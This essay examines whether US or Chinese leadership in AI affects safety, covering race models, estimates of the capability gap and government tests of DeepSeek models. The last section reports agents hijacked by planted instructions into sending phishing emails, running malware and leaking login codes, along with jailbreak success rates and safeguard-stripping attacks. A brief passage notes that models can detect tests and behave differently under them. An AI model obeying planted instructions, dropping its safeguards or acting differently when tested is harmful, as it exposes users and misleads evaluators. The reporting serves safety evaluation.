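# Does It Matter for Safety Which Country Leads in AI?

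## The claim that the leading country decides how safely AI is built

The leadership argument is the claim that the country leading in artificial intelligence (AI) decides the technology's norms and safety practices, so democracies must stay ahead. In practice, the democracy is the United States and the rival is China. American policy papers often use the phrase "adversarial nations", which also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China among them has laboratories near the frontier. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build frontier models in the United States. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba.

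A good deal of policy depends on this argument. Someone who accepts it can view export controls, the American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as a safety measure, and can view a safety rule that slows an American company as a danger. Whether either conclusion is sound depends on the exact version of the argument, and its advocates do not all make the same claim.

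### The argument in its advocates' words

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance". It says that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. On 21 September 2026, President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a social media post that named China as the main threat, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, tied the argument to safety, writing that the real threat is "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The same article traces earlier versions of the argument to a national commission under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which warned in 2021 that the country was not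 ready for China's progress, and to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) gives the fullest version of this claim. It describes two possible versions of that year. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls, American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and democracies use that time to set rules. In the second, Washington has done nothing more and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and army and by selling cheap systems abroad. To bring about the first, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and government help in exporting American AI.

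### Five claims in one argument

Taken apart, these statements contain at least five claims. Each could be true while the others are false.

1. The leader sets the norms.
2. An adversary's laboratories build less safe or less trustworthy systems.
3. A comfortable lead lets the leader be careful, while a close race does not.
4. Being first brings a security advantage that the leader will use well.
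5. Safety rules at home would cost the lead.

Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI arises will shape the rules for developing and using it. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. Values may spread through raw power, as British law and language did on the strength of the steam engine. They may spread through products, in which case the winner is whoever deliberately builds values in and gets the products adopted. Or rivals may negotiate controls, as Washington and Moscow eventually did over nuclear weapons. Technical superiority is decisive only in the first case, which Drexel thinks is the least likely because Chinese laboratories follow so closely. His best counterexample is the internet, which American engineers designed for openness and China turned into an instrument of censorship.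 One analogy settles little, but this one counts against the idea that norms automatically follow a technical lead, and it comes from a Hudson Institute fellow who wants America to win.

The claim about an adversary's laboratories mixes two faults that can occur separately. A model may be unsafe, for example because a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse) works on it easily. Or it may be untrustworthy, for example because Chinese regulations require its developer to "uphold core socialist values". Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also cites two tests of Chinese models. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a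 common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. In an independent assessment from April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused CBRN-related requests far less often than American frontier models did. Both tests measure refusals, so they are evidence about whether the models are safe, not whether they are trustworthy.

The argument for a comfortable lead is that it gives the leader time to be careful. Anthropic expects that if Chinese laboratories draw level, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. This is plausible, but a lead only makes caution easier, and someone still has to choose it. The companies that train the models also compete with others in their own country. If the United States is a year ahead of China while several American companies are within weeks of one another, no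 single company can take an extra year without falling behind its American rivals.

Anthropic illustrates the security advantage with its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American one, the Communist Party would have had it first. The promise that the leader will use the advantage well depends on Washington and the American companies. Not everyone in Washington puts caution first. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.

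The claim with the most immediate political use is that safety rules would make the leading country lose its lead. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, called giving up regulation to keep the lead the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argued that it makes sense only if extra speed produces a durable lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the resulting lead leaves the country safer on balance, and he rejected all three conditions. Anthropic does not make this claim. Its paper treats a government's reluctance to regulate as one of the drawbacks of a close race.

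The claim that every safety rule forfeits the lead conflicts with the argument that a lead gives a country time to be cautious, because using that time means giving up some of the lead. A politician who says both should explain how large the lead must grow before the country gives up some of it for safety. Anthropic's paper offers one of the few available figures, 12 to 24 months.

### What a lead is

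"Lead" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can refer to model capability, the meaning used here unless otherwise stated. It can also refer to compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models, or to adoption, the share of the world's businesses and governments that use a country's systems.

A country can lead on one measure and trail on others. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the United States produced 50 leading models to China's 30 and attracted $285.9 billion in private investment, while China accounted for 41% of top papers and led in robots. Anthropic ranks capability first but concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster. The Action Plan's phrase "largest AI ecosystem" seems closer to adoption, and the White House says in its web summary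 of the plan, also titled *America's AI Action Plan*, that it wants the world to adopt American systems, hardware and standards.

People who agree that America must lead in AI can still want opposite export policies, because they may mean different things by "lead." If leading depends on compute, the United States should keep its best chips out of China, but if it depends on adoption, selling them there may be the better strategy. Transformer reports that the chipmaker Nvidia makes the adoption argument.

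### Counting a lead in months

Most estimates of the capability gap give the number of months since the leader's best model performed as well as the follower's best model does now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, gave the best-documented estimate in May 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which means the developer published its trained parameters and anyone can run or alter it.

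CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each test question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty the model succeeds half the time, and its chances rise towards certainty as ability pulls ahead. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Out comes one ability score per model, on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the American model's odds on a typical task were more than ten times as good.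 The closest American match for V4 Pro was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. Hence the finding that V4 Pro trails the frontier by about 8 months.

DeepSeek reported that the same model matched American models only about two months old. CAISI traced the difference to the choice of tests. On public mathematics problems, V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5, scoring 97% against 100% on one set. On a private software test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests or let the answers leak into its training data, and private tests guard against both. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, which DeepSeek did not have to do for its own report. The eight-month estimate therefore deserves more weight than the two-month one. However, it comes from the US government, which has a stake in the question. The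 Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's chart, which showed the gap widening, with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, which showed it staying roughly constant.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar average gap using a different method. On its Capabilities Index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data run to December 2025.

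Even when analysts agree on the scores, they can convert them into months in different ways, because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in June with a score of 100, and American models reached 98 the previous October and 104 in January. The gap is eight months counting from October and five counting from January. The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's models and compare the lines. Epoch AI's figures show how much the method can matter. Since January 2026, it finds, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. Yet Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right, because a new American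 release immediately widens the gap in points, while the older model that the follower has just matched may still be quite recent.

Newer estimates are mostly similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That estimate covered only narrow cyber tasks, however, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute as finding a larger gap elsewhere. By late November 2026, the American lead seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch estimate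 of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, in CAISI | V4 Pro with US models, on tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with US models, on CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models since 2023 | 7 on average (4–14) |
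| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | about 6 overall, about 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models with closed models, cyber tasks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 |

A single ranking can mislead in either direction. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In July, when it ranked third, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, far fewer than the 28.5 completed by the best American models.

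Gaps measured in percentages mislead more than gaps measured in months. Caixin's report on the Stanford index gives a gap of 2.7% and describes it as near parity, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Abiri's case against a durable lead relies on a similar figure, a fall from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But models can be a few percent apart on tests that every good model nearly aces and still be half a year apart on hard ones. Measured in months, the change is less dramatic. Each American advance lasts a limited time, but the next one has so far arrived before China caught up, so the United States has kept its lead.

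All of these figures are also based on public release dates, but laboratories hold models back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and CAISI's comparison for V4 Pro covered only publicly released models. The true American lead may therefore be longer than the measured one. It could also be shorter, because Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models private, according to Anthropic.

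### Parity, a Chinese lead and Chinese dominance

Talk of losing the race to China conflates three outcomes. At parity, the best Chinese and American models are about equally capable. Under a Chinese lead, the best model is Chinese, and American laboratories are some months behind. Chinese dominance would be a lead so large, or so entrenched through adoption, that other countries had to accept Chinese systems and the Chinese rules that came with them.

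Anthropic's paper shows how easily different levels of Chinese progress can be confused. Its opening announcement describes a bad scenario in which China catches up with and even overtakes America, and authoritarian regimes shape the rules. But in the scenario itself, later in the paper, Chinese models are a few months behind. That is close to the situation in 2026, except that China adopts AI faster. Vance's picture of Americans enslaved to Chinese AI, by contrast, would require China to dominate.

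Of the five claims, the worry about hasty releases applies when the two countries are at or near parity. Unsafe Chinese models can do harm even if China does not lead, since anyone can download an open-weight model that ranks ninth. A country probably needs dominance to set norms worldwide. If China led by seven months, American laboratories would be in the position Chinese ones have been in since 2023. They would be behind, but able to build strong models and not forced to adopt the leader's norms. An American lead of that size has not made China follow American rules.

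One serious reply is that AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute leads to better methods, which in turn lead to a lasting advantage. If that feedback grows strong enough, a lead of months could become dominance, and it would matter very much who was ahead when the process sped up. Drexel doubts that such a runaway lead is likely. Anthropic itself expects a continuing contest and warns against picturing a finish line after which one side has won for good.

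### Who gains from which answer

The argument has supporters in both American parties. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Many supporters also have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic asks Washington to cut Chinese laboratories' access to chips and American models, and it competes with those laboratories. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, and cited the contest in support of faster data centre construction and looser copyright limits on training data. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its chief executive later bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". When the plan came out, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's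 Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from firms that stood to benefit, including the chip designer Arm, which looked forward to faster data centre building and more exports.

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. A writer in Transformer doubts that China is in the same race, noting that Beijing's main AI strategy never mentions human-level general AI and concentrates on spreading applications through the economy. A contributor to The Conversation accepts the danger of a Chinese lead but thinks that American regulation would slow both countries, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The critics also have affiliations and interests. Abiri teaches law at Peking University. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's approach to China. The Chinese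 government, whose ambassador called for a consensus-based global framework at the United Nations in September 2026, would lose little from an agreement that restrained the leading country.

This doesn't make anyone wrong, but it is a reason to ask who produced a given number and why. A narrow gap is welcome news for Chinese state media. It was also useful to David Sacks, the White House adviser, who took Kimi K3's success as proof that America must not slow its companies with excessive regulation.

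## Race models: when a lead makes the leader more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates the current rivalry with China, presents a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is tempted to skimp on safety in order to finish first. In the model, a lead makes the leader more careful, but how much more depends on how badly the follower wants to stop the leader from winning.

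### The model

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a team that wins with *s* = 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

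A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival wins safely. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that enmity can be high because the prize is large, as well as because the racers are hostile. When the prize is small, such as a slightly better fighter jet, even bitter rivals would not cut many corners on safety to be first.

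### How much caution a lead buys

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the closest follower by *D*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can hold back and let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can compete by taking fewer precautions. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and winning at that level is worth about *s* − *D*. Competing pays only if

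*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety as far as

*s* = *D*/*e* (at most 1)

before the follower prefers to compete. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues arrive at it again as a special case of a more general model.

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2. At maximum enmity, *e* = 1, it chooses *s* = 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, it chooses *s* = 0.5 with the same lead, and the risk drops to 50%. If enmity stayed at its maximum, the leader would need a lead of 0.5, two and a half times as long, to reduce the risk that much.

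One unit of *D* is the ground a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, so converting a lead in months to *D* requires an estimate of how many months those precautions add. If full precautions added a year, the average American lead of seven months that Epoch AI measured would be a *D* of about 0.58, which leaves a 42% risk of disaster at maximum enmity. If they added only six months, the same lead would be long enough for the leader to take every precaution and stay ahead. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this delay.

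Only the follower's enmity appears in the derivation, so the safety of an American lead depends on how much Beijing would fear an American victory, not on how much Washington would fear a Chinese one. A policy that lengthens the lead by holding the follower back can also increase that fear. If it raises the lead *D* from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubles the follower's enmity *e* from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The policy improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does.

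### What the teams know about each other

A lead has this effect only if the leader knows about it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams each know only their own capability, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), where *c* is its capability and *e* is its enmity, whatever the actual gap. A team with capability 1 and enmity 1 chooses 0.5 whether its rival has a capability of 0.2 or 0.95. If capabilities were public, it would choose 0.8 against the weaker rival and 0.05 against the stronger one. Knowing the gap therefore makes the leader more careful when the gap is large and more reckless when it is small. The United States and China are somewhere between the private and public cases, since outsiders can test released models but not the ones that laboratories hold back.

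In a third case, no team knows even its own capability, perhaps because nobody yet knows what it takes to build the technology, so all teams choose the same safety level. To compare the average risk in the three cases, Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The table applies their formulas to *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

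| What teams know | Safety of the winner (at most 1) | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 60% |
| Own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | *D*/*e* | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance of all capabilities is never less safe than private or public knowledge of them. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but only when enmity and *µ* are both low.

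An extra team usually adds risk, and always does when capabilities are public or wholly unknown. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on how much skill matters (*µ*). At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when *µ* = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when *µ* = 5. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. The benefit is small because it appears only where the race is already fairly safe.

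### Adding luck and time

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model of two states, the chance that one state wins is

*P* = σ(*m* × its lead in score)

where σ is the logistic function that CAISI also used, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60% of the time at *m* = 2 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better score always wins and the older model returns.

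Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, because cutting them no longer guarantees victory. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two exactly level states choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, where *e* is enmity and *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably the better score wins. At maximum enmity, safety is full at *m* = 2, falls to 0.2 at *m* = 10, and is zero when the better score always wins. A neck-and-neck race is therefore reckless in this model only if small advantages decide it. The researchers expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which arguably describes AI models built by scaling up their predecessors.

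They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was clearer, and the United States later tested its first bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere. The story fits the model, but fear of Germany was also growing, so we can't conclude from this example that decisiveness alone made the difference.

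Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suppose that autocracies mind less, by analogy with research on how democracies try to limit casualties in war. If so, races that involve autocracies are riskier, which gives some support to the preference for a democratic leader. But part of the added risk comes from the democracy, which takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

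In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower can do harm only by winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues start from the same assumption and then relax it, because both states may run risky tests during the race. The more overall safety depends on the loser's precautions, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each state gains less from its own caution.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), poses a bigger challenge to the claim. It models a race over many periods, and in each period either state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands the technology better. The follower can therefore cause a disaster while still behind.

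In one example, a follower that deploys the best version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it waited until it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable version with a 1% chance of disaster. A follower with little to lose may not wait. When enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, a gap between the two states is more dangerous than a tie. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the gap is safer than the tie.

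A follower a few months behind could therefore be more dangerous than one that has drawn level or one so far behind that it gives up. Stafford and colleagues do not convert their knowledge levels into months, so we cannot use their model to determine which of these positions China is in. They also warn against using it to justify widening or narrowing a gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, as in the other two, higher enmity never makes the race safer.

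### Amodei's case for a lead and Ding's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this claim to the United States and China in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. If the two countries were nearly even, he argued, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead, because AI's economic and military value was so great. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He preferred to get that lead through export controls, since speeding up American work would use up the time needed for caution.

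The formula *s* = *D*/*e* supports the core of Amodei's argument. With no lead, *s* is zero, and if six months were enough for every precaution, a two-year lead would be more than enough even at maximum enmity. But Amodei offered six months as a supposition, and he allowed that the whole approach might be futile. The models that include luck and time also weaken his description of a tie, because two evenly matched rivals may still be careful if small advantages don't decide the race or if waiting would make the technology much safer.

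Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic's *2028* paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He was not convinced that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes, and he quoted Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can reduce risk when capability is high. That finding doesn't support his point, because it concerns the number of teams rather than the size of a lead, and it holds only when teams don't know each other's capabilities. When they do, the same paper finds that the leader's safety rises with its lead. Stafford and colleagues' result about capable followers would have supported his point better.

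Ding's other objection is stronger. He argued that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments came to rely on chips themselves to verify an agreement. In the model's terms, controls might raise enmity as well as the lead. Anthropic instead expects that a lead of 12 to 24 months would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The models can't show which view is right, because enmity is fixed in them. Ding accepted that the controls might be justified despite the harm to cooperation, but wanted their supporters to acknowledge that harm.

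### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a country as a single actor, which leaves out the pressure that American companies put on one another. Amodei answers that one law can bind every company in a country, whereas no authority governs both the United States and China. That makes rivalry between companies easier to solve than rivalry between countries, but only if the government passes such a law.

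The model also doesn't let the follower copy from the leader. Copying would shrink *D* just as the leader was using it to work on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this omission and note that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

Teams in the race models also know exactly how dangerous their technology is. A real laboratory might believe that it had reached *s* = 0.9 when the true figure was 0.5, and release its system with most of its lead unused. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. Frontier AI models can often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Countries can also misjudge each other, so a country can take the risks of a follower when it is in fact ahead. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead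 in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team gives up speed to make its own AI safer. But safety research can be shared, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods. Sharing would let both sides be safer while giving up less speed, though Stafford and colleagues find that it can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, rivals hold back from their most powerful versions when deploying one carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but always use them when that risk is below about 17%. A modest safety improvement could therefore raise the overall risk by leading rivals to deploy versions they would otherwise have held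 back. This doesn't happen if the improvement is large enough, or if the rivals were going to deploy anyway. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a different exchange, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Whether the two can agree depends partly on the size of the gap between them.

Finally, a follower that expects to lose might attack before the leader can win. This danger grows with the lead, because a follower has the most reason to attack when it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a follower would attack: political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles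 in Cuba, and that many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where China and the United States could already end up fighting.

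## What tests of DeepSeek's models found

In the race models, safety depends on how much care the winner takes. Those who make the leadership argument add that Chinese laboratories build less safe systems than American ones, or systems that serve Beijing instead of their users. DeepSeek is a convenient test case because it publishes its weights, the trained parameters, so outsiders can run and examine the models. They have found political censorship and much weaker safeguards than in the best American models. They have found far less evidence that the safeguards are weak because the company is Chinese, and no evidence of deliberate sabotage.

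### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

In its Action Plan, the White House told CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate frontier models from China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

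In one test, CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that can act for their users, for instance by reading email and running programs. It gave the agents tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in material they would read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

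The same evaluation included the jailbreak test that Anthropic cites, in which R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models answered 8%. CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Two press summaries of the full technical report give some of the rates behind these ratios: *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) and *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review).

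| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Hijacking attempts that produced phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |
| Hijacking tests in which the agent tried to leak two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Answers in Chinese that matched misleading Party narratives | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |
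| Answers in English that matched misleading Party narratives | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |

The jailbreak and hijacking gaps are too large to be noise. V3.1 repeated a misleading Party narrative in only about one in eight of its Chinese-language answers, so that result is more modest than "four times as many" suggests. According to Daily Security Review, the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the domains and set-ups they tested.

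The evaluation also found that DeepSeek was behind on capability and that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less for comparable work. The cost finding soon went out of date. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American match, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Findings about safeguards can also go out of date, so they need checking on newer models.

### Safeguards in V4 Pro

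CAISI's published evaluation of V4 Pro, the source of its eight-month estimate of the American lead, included no results for safeguards or censorship. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the model's safeguards that same month. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked the model for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request. Under three kinds of attack, none requiring much skill, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The answers were useful because the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. One of the attacks was already public and had worked on DeepSeek's previous model.

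A perfect record on direct requests is therefore very weak evidence of how a model will hold up against someone trying to get around its safeguards. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own online service, whereas CAISI ran downloaded weights, so the weakness does not depend on who hosts the model.

However, FAR.AI did not test an American model with the same attacks, so its results show that V4 Pro's safeguards are weak but not how much weaker they are than those of other models. An earlier FAR.AI study, *Illusory Safety* (2025), is a reason to be cautious about that comparison. It found that safeguards were easy to remove from R1 and from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to retrain.

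In July 2026, CAISI included V4 in a comparison of agent security and safeguards that focused on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, so Chinese laboratories appear to differ in how secure their models are.

### Whether the safeguards are weak because DeepSeek is Chinese

In NIST's announcement of the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, so we can't conclude much from its results about Chinese AI in general, let alone all foreign AI. Lutnick also credited President Trump's Action Plan and promised continued American leadership. His framing doesn't change the rates CAISI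 measured, but it is a good reason to look at which models CAISI compared and how.

GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, so their makers run them on their own servers and can add filters that screen requests and answers. Ticong reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, which come without such filters. CAISI said that in its July 2026 tests, the American models had the same system-level safeguards that the public gets, while the Chinese models had none added, as would be the case for anyone hosting them. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker faces in practice, but it is a less fair measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

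The best control for openness would be an American open-weight model. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who develops deliberately uncensored models, called the evaluation a "hit piece" and complained that it left out open models such as Llama and Mistral. CAISI did include OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives only combined security results for the American models. It compares DeepSeek with "U.S. frontier models" on hijacking and "U.S. reference models" on jailbreaks, without listing the models in either group. Ticong reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12% of jailbroken requests. If gpt-oss was among them, an open-weight model can resist jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's, and openness doesn't explain the gap. Hartford says the larger version of gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he gives no measurements.

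gpt-oss is reasonably close to V3.1 in capability. In a table that CAISI published in December 2025 with its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss scored higher than V3.1 on one set of cyber tasks (49.5% to 40%) and lower on software engineering (42.6% to 54.8%).

The networking company Cisco has published security scores for both. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on eight open-weight models, first with single messages and then over whole conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

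| Model | Developer's country | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | France | 22% | 93% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | United States | 17% | 87% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | China | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18% | 80% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | United States | 6% | 54% |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7% | 48% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | United States | 6% | 40% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | United States | 15% | 26% |

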